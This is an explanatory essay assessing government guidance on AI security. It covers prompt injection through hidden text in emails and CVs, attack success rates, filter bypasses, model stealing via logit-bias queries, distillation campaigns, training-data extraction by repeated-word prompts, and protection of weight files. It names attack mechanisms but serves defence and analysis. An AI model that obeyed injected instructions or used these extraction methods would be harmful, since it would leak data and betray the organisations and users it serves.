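*Deploying* gives reasonable advice on adversarial examples. The NSA and its partners recommend adversarial testing whenever somebody modifies the model, and alerts for "oracle-style" attempts, in which an attacker uses the model's answers as a guide. Such alerts could catch someone who uploads the same song at 1%, 2% and 3% above normal speed, but not a museum visitor who has practised at home on a similar scanner, because the museum's system would have no record of the practice attempts.

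### Input checks on ordinary prose

The NSA and its partners prescribe "validation and sanitization protocols for all input data" against prompt injection. Validation rejects input that doesn't have the expected form, and sanitisation removes dangerous parts or makes them harmless. Both work well for a field that should contain a date, but a chatbot should accept any sentence, and English has no special character that marks an instruction. A filter can block a well-known phrase, but David C warns against relying on lists of such phrases because attackers can reword an attack in infinite ways.

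The advice's placement under the heading "Secure exposed APIs" is also unhelpful, because it suggests an outsider sending requests to the system. The words "all input data" cover the hostile email that the registrar's assistant fetched itself, but an organisation could easily check every request from outside and forget to check the text its own assistant retrieves.

It is still worth using a program to delete white-on-white text, tiny print and invisible characters before the input reaches the model. This would have stopped both the registrar's email and the applicant's CV. Attackers would then have to put their instructions in visible text, which makes an attack harder if someone still reads the mail. However, many people want an assistant so that they don't have to read it themselves.

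*Engaging* also advises organisations to watch for frequent, repetitive prompts, which can signal automated prompt injection, and *Deploying* has similar advice. This may catch a direct attacker who has to experiment on the organisation's own system. But an indirect attacker can subscribe to the same assistant, practise on it, and then send the museum a single email. Anthropic points out in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (a report on the model's tests) that one hidden text on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it. David C suggests looking for failed tool calls instead, since an attacker who is still refining an attack will probably cause some.

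Newer filters are AI models trained to recognise injected instructions. In the guidance on agents, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend these filters, but say that strong input controls can only "partially mitigate" many common risks. This is more cautious than the advice in *Deploying*, although *Deploying* said only that its advice would "reduce the risk".

A strict filter can also stop an assistant from completing most of its tasks. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes tests of PromptGuard, which discards any email or document it flags. Under one attack, PromptGuard blocked slightly more than a rival defence, but the agent using it completed the user's real task only 16.19% of the time because the filter had discarded data the agent needed. An attacker seeking only to cause disruption could probably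 exploit this by adding suspicious sentences to legitimate documents.

Filters also tend to perform better against a fixed list of attacks than against attackers who can adapt, and adaptive attackers have defeated many published filters. Anthropic warns that fixed test sets can give a false sense of security, citing a 2025 paper on adaptive attacks, *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr and colleagues.

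Developers can also retrain the model on successful attacks, but a large collection of attacks may contain little variety. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran two automated attack tools against the same small model. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers retrained the model separately on each collection, then tried new attacks on 40 tasks chosen because the original model was weak on them. In the worst case, the model trained on the larger collection failed on 19 tasks and the model trained on the smaller one failed on 11.

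That test was small, but the larger collection gave the worse defence in three of four such comparisons. According to Help Net Security, the researchers think the tools kept rewording a few tricks that worked. Their own method rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Attackers who kept rewriting their injections for about 250 tries still broke into up to 10% of the 40 weak spots. A buyer should therefore ask a vendor how many different techniques its tests covered, and give less weight to the number of attacks.

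### What the attack rates in 2026 measure

Anthropic publishes unusually detailed figures on prompt injection. VentureBeat notes that its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 separates the results by surface, the kind of environment the agent works in, and that other developers' cards don't. The table uses figures from Anthropic's Opus 5 system card to compare Opus 4.8 with its successor, Opus 5. Both models reasoned in writing before acting. Each cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt did.

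| Surface, and attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8, no added safeguards | Opus 4.8, with safeguards | Opus 5, no added safeguards | Opus 5, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 200 attempts | 7.03%; 23 of 40 | 2.09%; 15 of 40 | 0.56%; 13 of 40 | 0.18%; 4 of 40 |
| Graphical interface, 200 attempts | 7.14%; 7 of 14 | 5.11%; 8 of 14 | 0.54%; 1 of 14 | 0.25%; 1 of 14 |
| Web browser, 10 attempts | 31.5%; 81 of 129 | 0.08%; 1 of 129 | 3.70%; 11 of 129 | 0%; 0 of 129 |

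Probes safeguard coding and graphical interfaces by inspecting what a tool returns before the model acts on it. They are a modern form of the input filtering that the agencies recommend. In the browser, Anthropic combined the probes with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions.

An attacker may need only one success, so a low success rate per attempt can understate the risk. Without the probes, about 45 of 8,000 coding attacks on Opus 5 worked, and they were spread over 13 of the 40 scenarios. An attacker with 200 tries per scenario therefore got through in about a third of the scenarios, and in a tenth of them when the probes were on.

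Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success, but by less than independent attempts would. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for an older model from a test by the security firm Gray Swan. A single very strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6% and 100 attempts 63%. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, 100 attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time (1 − 0.953^100). The measured figure is presumably lower because nearly every attack fails in some scenarios, while others are easy to attack.

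Where a model is used can affect its vulnerability to prompt injection more than which model it is. Without safeguards, attacks on Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, succeeded 0.45% of the time in coding and 29.7% of the time in the browser, although the two tests also used different attacks. The gap was wider for Opus 4.6, from February 2026. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment all failed. On a graphical interface, the first attempt worked 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th the success rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. An organisation that looked only at the coding figure would underestimate the risk of letting the model operate a desktop.

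Filters also differ a lot in quality. In an earlier browser test with 100 attempts per environment, Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 8.0% against Opus 4.5 without safeguards. Its old safeguards lowered the rate only to 7.6%, and its improved ones to 1.4%. An organisation could have followed the advice to filter its input by using either version.

No attacks succeeded against Anthropic's Opus 5 in the 129 browser scenarios, which led The Decoder to run the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. I would read the result more cautiously, whichever laboratory it came from, because even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 2%.

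The scenarios aren't a random sample, and a determined attacker would study both layers of the defence first. Opus 4.6's perfect coding score is a reason for caution, because a few months later attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 23 of 40 coding scenarios. Opus 4.8 may have been weaker, but it seems more likely that the later test was harder.

The system card also compares different companies' models, using 1,130 attacks from a competition that Gray Swan ran. Gray Swan built the benchmark with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and several developers. The probability that an attack succeeded within 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks were fixed in advance, a weakness that Anthropic itself warns about. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards but tested the others through their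 public services, which may have had some.

Anthropic argues that its adaptive tests are harsher than real attacks, because real attackers usually don't know the exact setup and they risk detection with every attempt. That is probably true of an attack on one particular company, but it is less reassuring for text hidden on a popular web page. In the comparison, single attempts against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. At that rate, if 10,000 assistants read the page, an average of 20 would follow the hidden text.

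Outside researchers were also still breaking real products in July. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) reports that four teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days. The targets included Anthropic's browser extension. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) concludes that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases, and the figures support both conclusions.

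### Limiting what a deceived model can do

If some attacks will always get through, it makes sense to plan for the model being deceived. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and wants designers to focus on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. Such a safeguard is ordinary program code. If the code allows the registrar's assistant to send messages only to colleagues, no wording in an email can make it send one to a stranger.

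He recommends giving a model that reads someone's text no more privileges than that person has, a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. A stranger can't search the registrar's mailbox, so the registrar's assistant shouldn't be able to search it while a stranger's email is in its prompt. The agencies' advice on permissions for agents is based on the same reasoning.

The rule is dependable but restrictive, because an assistant that can't search old messages after reading a new one can't answer many of the questions the registrar would like to ask. David C also points to a less restrictive 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich. One model sees only the user's request and plans the steps. Another model, with no tools, reads the outside text, and ordinary code controls where the resulting data may go. A hidden instruction can spoil the summary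 but can't add a step to the plan. This works less well when the right steps depend on the emails themselves, as when the registrar asks the assistant to deal with whatever her lenders want.

In their guidance on agents, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners want human approval for actions where mistakes could do serious harm, including sending data out of the network. But they also say agents "should consider the trust level of data sources when making decisions", which relies on the judgement of the model the attacker is trying to deceive. It would be safer for the software around the model to track where each text came from and restrict the agent accordingly.

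Filters are still useful as an additional layer, especially where the restrictions have to be loose or the answer itself can do harm. The model that scores CVs, for example, has no tools to take away but can still recommend the wrong applicant. David C advises that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. The museum could let the model check whether each application is complete and have a person decide whom to interview.

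## Theft of models and of the data inside them

An attacker can steal from an AI system without changing anything in it. *Engaging* uses "model stealing" to mean both copying a model through its answers and prompting it to reveal its training data. *Deploying* adds theft of the weight file. Anyone with an account can try to copy a model, but stealing the weight file requires access to the computers that store it. Leaked training data often harms people who have never dealt with the model's owner.

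### One insurance quote at a time

In *Engaging*, the Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the example of an insurance company whose model quotes prices to customers. A competitor sends the model enough queries to build a replica, and so benefits from the insurer's investment without sharing the cost.

Suppose each quote is a base price plus a fixed amount for each of 20 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the customer has a garage. The competitor asks for a quote for a customer for whom all 20 answers are no, then changes one answer at a time. After 21 quotes it has an exact copy of the pricing model. Real pricing is rarely this simple. For example, a fast car may add more to the price for a young driver than for an old one. The competitor would therefore collect thousands of quotes for invented customers and train its own model on them, producing what the Centre calls an "approximate replica".

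*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two aims in copying a model, accuracy and fidelity. An accurate copy does the job about as well as the original, which is enough for a competitor. A high-fidelity copy gives the same answer as the original to every input, including unusual ones, which would suit someone who wants to test adversarial examples in private.

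The insurer can't hide its quotes, because they are what it sells. But it can limit how many each visitor gets, and watch for anyone who requests 5,000 quotes for people who differ only in age.

### What the scores of five words give away

Carlini and colleagues tried to recover the actual weights of commercial language models rather than just build replicas, and they succeeded for one layer. The companies have since changed their services, so the attack is mainly of historical interest, but it shows how a harmless-looking API feature can expose a model.

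A language model picks its next token by giving every token in its vocabulary a score. Just before that, it has condensed the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state h. The last layer is a table of weights, W, which turns the hidden state into scores:

scores = Wh

The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden state. One version of Meta's LLaMA has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens but only 4,096 numbers in its hidden state.

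In a toy model with five words and a hidden state of two numbers, each word's score is the first number in its row of W times the first hidden number, plus the second number in the row times the second hidden number.

| Word | Row of W | Prompt A, h = (1, 2) | Prompt B, h = (3, 1) | Prompt C, h = (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| no | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| maybe | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 10 |
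| knife | (2, 1) | 4 | 7 | 15 |
| umbrella | (1, −1) | −1 | 2 | 0 |

The attacker sees only the scores in the last three columns. In every row, the score for prompt C is twice the score for A plus the score for B. The scores for any further prompt would also be a mixture of the scores for A and B, because the model has only two hidden numbers to vary. The rank of the table is the number of columns that aren't mixtures of the others. However many answers the attacker collects, the rank can't exceed the size of the hidden state.

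Computers round their results, so the columns never match a mixture exactly. The attacker therefore calculates the table's singular values, which measure how much the columns vary in each independent direction. In the toy case they are about 21.9, 2.7 and 0. Rounding would make the last value tiny instead of zero, so the attacker would look for a sudden drop. Carlini and colleagues tested this on six open models and found the hidden size to within one for five of them. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768, and the model turned out to effectively use only 757 dimensions.

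The same answers also reveal most of the information about W. Columns A and B are W multiplied by a two-by-two table of the hidden states for those prompts. The attacker can't see the hidden states, and so can't undo that multiplication to recover W exactly.

No commercial service that the researchers knew of returned all the scores. OpenAI's API returned the log probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, and it let customers add a bias to the score of any token they chose. An attacker could add a large bias B to four unlikely tokens, which lifted them into the top five beside the usual favourite, R. A log probability is the token's score minus a term that is the same for every token in the answer, so the term disappears when the attacker subtracts one from another. If y is a log probability and z a score, then for each lifted token i

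z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B.

Each query returns four scores, and the attacker repeats the query for the rest of the vocabulary. Extracting the full last layer cost $4 in queries for OpenAI's small model ada and $12 for babbage. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the researchers recovered only the hidden size, for $200 and $800. They estimated that extracting the whole layer would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but did not attempt it because they wanted to protect the weights. OpenAI confirmed that all the sizes were correct.

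After the researchers reported the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block it or make it more expensive. The paper suggests several ways to do this, such as refusing queries that use the bias and the log probabilities together, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Removing the log probabilities isn't enough, because an attacker can raise a token's bias until the model chooses it, and the bias needed reveals the score. The best version of this method took 3.7 queries per score.

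The researchers saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond the last layer, so it never came close to producing a working copy. A month later, the NSA and its partners recommended in *Deploying* that APIs return only the minimal data a task requires, and the attack is still good evidence for that recommendation. Few customers need a bias setting, and those who do can often use a list of forbidden words instead.

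### Millions of answers as training material

Distillation, the copying that AI companies complain about today, is closer to the insurance example. A developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, but it becomes model stealing when a competitor does it without permission.

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a June letter to two US senators, Anthropic also accused Alibaba of collecting over 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, as reported in Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. By September the company was accusing seven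 laboratories, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). All these figures come from Anthropic.

| Laboratory | Exchanges, February account | Exchanges, September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Named |
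| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million, June to July |

The June letter and the September report overlap, so their figures for Alibaba shouldn't be added. If both are right, either at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges came after 5 June or Anthropic only later recognised earlier traffic as Alibaba's, and both explanations would suggest weaknesses in its defences.

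Spreading the queries over many accounts makes them hard to notice. The 28.8 million exchanges described in the letter went through almost 25,000 accounts in 45 days. That is about 26 per account per day, which a busy office worker might send. At the peak described in September, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly three million exchanges a day, or roughly 850 each. A limit on exchanges per account would catch the second pattern but not the first.

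The provider has to compare accounts with each other. Anthropic looked for shared payment methods, coordinated timing, and variations of one prompt that arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. In *Deploying*, the NSA and its partners already advised operators to monitor for attempts to "aggregate inference responses", which fits this problem, but they didn't mention that the attempts might come from thousands of seemingly unrelated accounts.

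Outsiders can't check most of these claims. Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses and request metadata, in some cases with confirmation from other companies, but its post doesn't include the records. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter because it competes with the accused companies and supports restrictions on chip exports to China. It argues in the post that distillation strengthens the case for those restrictions.

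Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek to a committee of the US House of Representatives in February. PC Gamer reports that the Chinese embassy called a White House memo on the subject "pure slander". *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, who calls distillation a common technique and the accusations an attempt to hold China back. Anthropic accused SenseTime too three months later.

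The US government has since sided with the US companies. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued an advisory on the subject, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. No foreign agency signed it, so it isn't part of the joint series. The agencies name six China-based companies, five of which are also on Anthropic's list, and claim that distillation is the core of those companies' AI development.

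At least one claim in the advisory can't be right as written. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1, which the advisory itself dates to early 2025. Later versions of DeepSeek's models may have been distilled from GPT-5.

Even accurate counts would measure only the number of answers collected, not how much they improved a model. Measuring the improvement would require training the same model with and without the answers. Distillation probably helped, since companies would be unlikely to put in this much effort without some benefit. But the agencies' claim that it is the "critical core" of Chinese AI development needs more evidence than a count of exchanges.

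A provider has to show users a model's answers, but it can hide the reasoning the model writes first, which is especially useful for training other models. According to Infobae, Alibaba's operators added the same instruction to every request to make Claude write out its reasoning, and Moonshot obtained reasoning by replaying material between sessions. Hiding the reasoning is therefore worthwhile, but attackers sometimes obtain it anyway.

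The US agencies recommend that companies detect suspicious accounts, share what they find with each other and with cloud providers, and "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers to make the answers less useful. The last measure worries me mainly because it could harm honest customers. A museum that uses the same prompt to have a model describe 40,000 catalogue entries looks much like a distiller. If the provider secretly gives it worse answers, the museum may publish them, whereas if the provider blocked its account, the museum would at least know to complain.

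### Guarding the weight file

All of these accusations concern a model's answers. A stolen weight file is a greater loss, because the thief gets an exact copy that runs without the owner's filters or logs, and the owner can't switch it off. *Deploying*, from the NSA and its partners, recommends several controls but doesn't match them to particular attackers. The table gives a rough estimate of how much each control would help.

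| Control | Customer with an API account | Criminal with one stolen password | Dishonest administrator | Foreign intelligence service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal API output | Makes copying harder | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Isolated weight storage | Not needed | Often stops | Slows | Slows |
| Encryption, with keys in a hardware security module | Not needed | Stops theft of disks and backups | Stops theft of disks and backups | Slows |
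| Two-person control | Not needed | Usually stops | Stops, unless a colleague helps | Slows |
| Side-channel protection | Useful on shared hardware | No effect | Little effect | Makes spying from nearby harder |

Isolated storage means keeping the weights in a protected vault or in a separate part of the network with very few connections. If only the scanner's server can reach the museum's stored weights, a criminal who takes over a computer in the ticket office has no direct route to them.

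A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that stores encryption keys and uses them on request, so someone who steals an encrypted disk or backup can't read it. But a model has to be decrypted before it can run, and an intruder who controls the server can copy the weights from memory while the model is running. In *AI Data Security*, the NSA and its partners recommend secure enclaves, which isolate data from the rest of the computer during processing. Enclaves would reduce this risk, and *Deploying* should have mentioned them alongside encryption.

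The agencies also suggest storing the weights themselves in a hardware security module. That sounds impractical for a large model, because these devices hold keys of a few dozen bytes, while a model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

Under two-person control, nobody can access the model's weights alone, so a stolen password is not enough and a dishonest administrator needs an accomplice. The weak point is the server that runs the model, because it must be able to reload the weights after a power cut without two people present. An administrator who can change that server's software alone can make it send the weights elsewhere. Two-person control therefore has to cover changes to the server too, which makes routine maintenance slower and more expensive.

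Large models are harder to steal unnoticed because they take longer to transfer. At 10 megabits per second, copying out a 140-gigabyte model takes about 31 hours, which gives a monitoring system a fair chance to detect the theft. A 100-megabyte bag-scanning model would take 80 seconds at the same speed.

A side channel is an unintended source of information about a computation, such as its timing, its power use or the radio waves the hardware gives off. Carlini and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which an attacker on the same server as a model worked out the sizes of all its hidden layers. These sizes are part of the model's design, not its weights. The agencies recommend protection against such leaks only "as feasible", and most organisations won't find it feasible. The agencies also advise disabling hardware communication features that nobody needs, which is within any organisation's means.

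None of these controls would reliably keep out an intelligence service that is willing to spend years and recruit insiders. A company whose model cost hundreds of millions to train should still adopt all of them, because they force such an attacker to take more risks. The museum can reasonably stop at isolation, encryption and a short list of people with access. It owes its supplier those three measures because, if the supplier has installed the same model at 200 museums, a thief can steal it from whichever museum is least careful.

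### Getting training data back out

A stolen model can also leak its training data, and the thief can query it without limit. But in the best-known case of such a leak, which *Engaging* cites as a warning, the researchers had only ordinary customer access. They asked ChatGPT to repeat a word forever, and it began to reproduce its training data.

The study, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023), counted a text as extracted if the model produced at least 50 tokens in a row that exactly matched its training data. It set the threshold at 50 because newly published news articles, apart from quotations, never shared more than 25 tokens in a row with older text.

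Researchers first tested nine open models whose training data is public, so that they could look up every match. Each model generated a billion tokens in response to short random snippets of Wikipedia. Between 0.16% and 1.44% of the output belonged to memorised passages, and larger models generally reproduced more.

ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5 Turbo, seemed much safer. With similar prompts, only 0.02% of its output matched known text, because its chatbot training made it reply to text instead of continuing it. The researchers got around this by asking it to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever. After a few hundred repetitions, it began producing other text. Most of this was nonsense, but some was copied word for word from its training data. It produced copied text about 150 times as often as before.

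OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so the researchers compared the output with nine terabytes of public web text. For $200 they extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. They also checked 15,000 outputs and found that 16.9% contained memorised personal information, such as the phone number in an email signature. The comparison missed many memorised passages. When the researchers searched the web by hand for 494 outputs, they found 150 of them, but the nine terabytes contained only 70.

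The choice of word mattered, for reasons nobody has explained well. Prompts using "company" produced training data over 164 times as often as those using "know", and words of more than one token never worked. The trick failed on every other commercial model the researchers tried, and they gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before they published, so it is poor evidence of how easily a current chatbot leaks. The more lasting result is that chatbot training had hidden the memorised text without removing it. A developer who asks a model for private data a few hundred times and gets only refusals therefore can't conclude that the data is gone.

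Extraction is one of three attacks on training data that are easy to confuse. In membership inference, another of the three, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether the model was trained on it. Finding out can be harmful by itself. For example, if a hospital trained a model only on patients with HIV, anyone who can show that a neighbour's record was in the data learns the neighbour's diagnosis.

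Nasr and colleagues used membership inference to distinguish text ChatGPT had memorised from text it had made up. They compared how well the model could predict a passage with how well an ordinary compression program could shrink it. A list of repeated words is easy both to predict and to compress, so predicting it well doesn't suggest memorisation. A stranger's postal address compresses badly, so if the model predicts it well, the address was probably in its training data.

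In model inversion, an attacker uses a model's answers to infer an input it was trained on. Suppose the museum's staff entrance uses a face recognition system that reports a confidence score for each match. An attacker with access to its API starts with a blurred face, makes small changes, and keeps each one that raises the score for the registrar. The final picture may resemble her. If the system reports only "admitted" or "refused", the attacker gets far less information.

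That is why, in *Deploying*, the NSA and its partners recommend keeping model output to a minimum to protect against model inversion. They don't define the term, though, and they put the advice under the heading "Protect model weights", so a reader could easily mistake model inversion for a kind of weight theft.

*AI Data Security*, by the NSA and its partners, advises organisations to classify an AI system's output at the same level as its input. This rule covers all three attacks fairly well. If the museum fine-tunes a model on confidential loan agreements, it should assume that the model can repeat them, and give access only to people who are allowed to read them.

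### Differential privacy and its price

The agencies also recommend ways to keep private data out of the model. Data masking replaces real details with realistic invented ones, such as a different phone number. In federated learning, several organisations each train on their own data and send only the results to a central model. The raw data stays with each organisation, but the finished model may still have memorised parts of it.

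Only differential privacy comes with a mathematical guarantee. Let M be a training procedure that involves some random noise, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one person's record. M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

In words, adding or removing one person's data can't change the probability of any outcome by more than a factor of e^ε. The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means more privacy. Versions used in practice often add a second small number, δ, to the right-hand side to allow for rare exceptions.

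The formula limits membership inference. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that your record is in the data. After studying the model, the attacker can be at most 52.5% sure if ε is 0.1, and 73% sure if ε is 1. If ε is 8, the limit is 99.97%, which offers almost no protection. A buyer can therefore learn very little from a supplier's claim of differential privacy unless the supplier states ε.

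This protection makes published figures less accurate, which matters most for small counts. Suppose the museum wants to publish how many of its 200 employees have a certain illness, and the true number is eight. The standard method adds random noise with an average size of 1/ε. With ε at 1, the published figure is typically off by one, which is tolerable. With ε at 0.1, it is typically off by ten, which makes it useless. Either error would be negligible in a count of 80,000 visitors.

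When training a model, the developer similarly limits how far any one example can shift the weights and adds noise to each step, with all the steps sharing one budget. The model still learns what thousands of examples have in common, but it tends to lose what only a few of them show. A bag scanner trained this way might recognise kitchen knives as well as before but miss a ceramic blade that appears in only three training pictures, which makes the method a poor choice for a security device.

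The NSA and its partners acknowledge the conflict between privacy and accuracy, and warn that such techniques may require too much computing to be practical. They don't say how large ε should be. A small organisation will usually find it easier to remove names and addresses from the data before training, or to leave out the most sensitive records.

### What staff type into somebody else's model

Most organisations never train a model, and the data they are most likely to lose is what their employees type into one. *Engaging* has become stricter about this since 2024. In the original version, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2024) asked organisations to be cautious about what they and their staff provide, and to train staff on what they may enter. The Centre later added a summary at the top telling readers not to enter sensitive or classified information without approval. The newer rule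 is better because "be cautious" leaves each employee to decide alone, usually in a hurry.

The Centre suggests that organisations ask a supplier whether it retrains its model on customers' inputs, which countries the data passes through, and what happens to the data when the contract ends. It also suggests using a private version of the service where one exists. Even a supplier that doesn't retrain on inputs may store every conversation for months, and a thief who breaks into that store can read the museum's loan agreement directly, without having to extract it from a model.

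A supplier might also pass the data on. Infobae reports that Anthropic claims Moonshot secretly forwarded about 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude within ten days and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. DeepSeek allegedly did the same to people who used its models through certain outside tools. If that is true, an employee who pasted a contract into Kimi could also have sent it to a second company in another country, through a fraudulent account. A customer who asked the questions in *Engaging* would have learned of this only if the supplier disclosed it.

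Resellers are a similar risk. In its February account, Anthropic describes services that sell access to Claude through networks of false accounts and mix distillation traffic with the requests of unrelated customers. A department that gets suspiciously cheap access to a well-known model may be sending its documents through one of these services. Organisations should buy access from the developer or a cloud company they already know, and tell staff which tool to use. Banning other tools without approving an alternative mostly leads staff to use their private accounts, where the employer can't negotiate the terms or see what they have pasted.

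## Securing and monitoring the system that runs the model

An organisation that runs a model on its own server keeps its data away from AI suppliers, but it has to defend the server itself. In *Deploying*, the NSA and its partners start from the premise that "models are software, and, like all other software, may have vulnerabilities". They therefore want organisations to apply ordinary security to the network, accounts and operating system, and to add measures specific to AI. An attacker who wants to get a knife past the museum's bag scanner could spend weeks designing a pattern that fools the model, but logging in and switching off the alarm is much quicker if nobody has changed the server's factory password.

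A flawed model is usually harder to repair than ordinary software. A programmer can usually correct the faulty line in a program without changing the rest, but a model has no such line. Retraining an image model to recognise one kind of knife may also change its answers to other pictures. Ordinary security restricts access to a model but can't repair one that is already flawed.

### Who answers for the system

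The agencies want the person responsible for the organisation's cyber security to be responsible for the AI system's security too. Departments other than IT often buy AI systems. The museum's head of security might order the scanner along with new cameras and have the installer plug it into the nearest network socket, and the IT staff can't patch its server if they don't know it exists. *Deploying* therefore tells such departments to confirm with IT that the system's environment meets the organisation's standards, and to record who does what and which risks the organisation accepts.

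Organisations should also require the main developer to provide a threat model, which describes how an attacker might get into the system and what they could do there. For example, the scanner's supplier knows that its technicians install new weights through a maintenance connection. The museum's staff might never notice this connection, and an attacker who did could use it to install a backdoored model. Once the staff know about it, they can close it between visits. The museum will have to add to the threat model, because the supplier doesn't know the museum's network and has some reason to leave out embarrassing weaknesses. The museum should ask for the threat model before signing the contract, while it still has some bargaining power.

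### Network boundaries, zero trust and containers

The agencies recommend separating the AI system from everything else with firewalls that block every connection not on an allow list. The scanner's server has to receive pictures from the cameras and send alarms to the guards' screen, but it needs few other connections, so its list can be short. Malicious code in a model file might still run, but the short list would make it hard to send the weights or any passwords to the code's author.

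A firewall does little about an attacker who is already behind it. Zero trust, which *Deploying* also recommends, assumes that a breach is inevitable or has already happened. On a traditional network, a computer in the ticket office might open the folder of training pictures just because it is inside the building. Under zero trust, the server checks who is asking, from which device, and whether that person needs the folder. This interrupts data poisoning by an intruder who has taken over an office computer, but not by a guard who mislabels pictures, because labelling them is part of his job.

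The agencies also want a way to block suspicious users immediately and, in a major incident, to cut all incoming connections to the model. If the museum cut those connections, staff would have to search every bag by hand. An attacker who knew what triggers an automatic shutdown could cause one on the busiest day of the year. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026), which covers general security for large organisations, recommends automated responses that are "pre-approved, narrowly-scoped, and reversible". The same limits make sense for the museum. It could let software block one suspicious account, but a person should decide whether to shut down the scanner.

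The model should run in a hardened container or virtual machine on the server. A container confines a program to the files and connections it needs, and hardening removes unnecessary functions. A virtual machine gives the program a simulated computer with its own operating system. Both limit how far malicious code in a model file can spread, provided nobody stores passwords or training data in the same container. An attacker may still escape a container through a flaw in the core of the host's operating system, which containers share, or in the graphics processor's driver. The agencies therefore tell organisations to follow hardware makers' security notices and install their patches.

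### Logins and queries

A stolen administrator password can defeat most of these barriers. *Deploying* therefore calls for phishing-resistant multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity that a fake website can't pass on. A security key qualifies, unlike a six-digit code from a phone, because it checks the site's address and won't respond to the wrong one. Someone who falls for a fake login page will type the phone code into it too. Phishing-resistant authentication makes it much harder for an outsider with a stolen password to copy or replace the weights.

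Administrators should also use privileged access workstations, computers reserved for administration. Otherwise an administrator might log in with the security key and then open an infected attachment on the same computer, letting an attacker use the session the key had just approved. For access in general, the NSA and its partners prefer rules based on attributes to rules based only on roles. A role-based rule might let every technician change the scanner's settings, while an attribute-based rule could allow changes only from a museum workstation during scheduled maintenance.

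Everyone else reaches the model through its API, which should identify each caller and encrypt the traffic. An attacker who wants to copy the model from its answers, or to try altered pictures until one gets through, then needs an account that the museum can limit or close. Identifying callers doesn't help against indirect prompt injection, because the caller is an honest employee.

### Outside testers and updates

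The agencies recommend that outside experts audit a system and try to break into it before it goes live. The testers might find a forgotten maintenance connection, or show that a scanner misses a knife behind a patterned scarf. But their findings apply only to the system they tested, and may not hold if the supplier delivers a new model a few months later.

*Deploying* therefore recommends a full evaluation of accuracy, performance and security whenever an organisation changes to another version of a model. This can catch a poisoned update, at least if the poison makes the model noticeably worse. But the evaluation takes time, and the recommendation seems to conflict with the 2023 guidelines, in which the UK National Cyber Security Centre and its partners tell providers to include automated updates by default in every product.

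The museum can follow both pieces of advice by installing urgent security patches quickly and holding back new models until it has evaluated them. The guidelines also recommend that providers help customers evaluate changes, for example with previews and versioned APIs. A customer can then stay on the old model while testing the new one.

### What to log, and what counts as normal

Between them, *Engaging* and *Deploying* ask organisations to record nearly everything that happens in and around the model.

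| Record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
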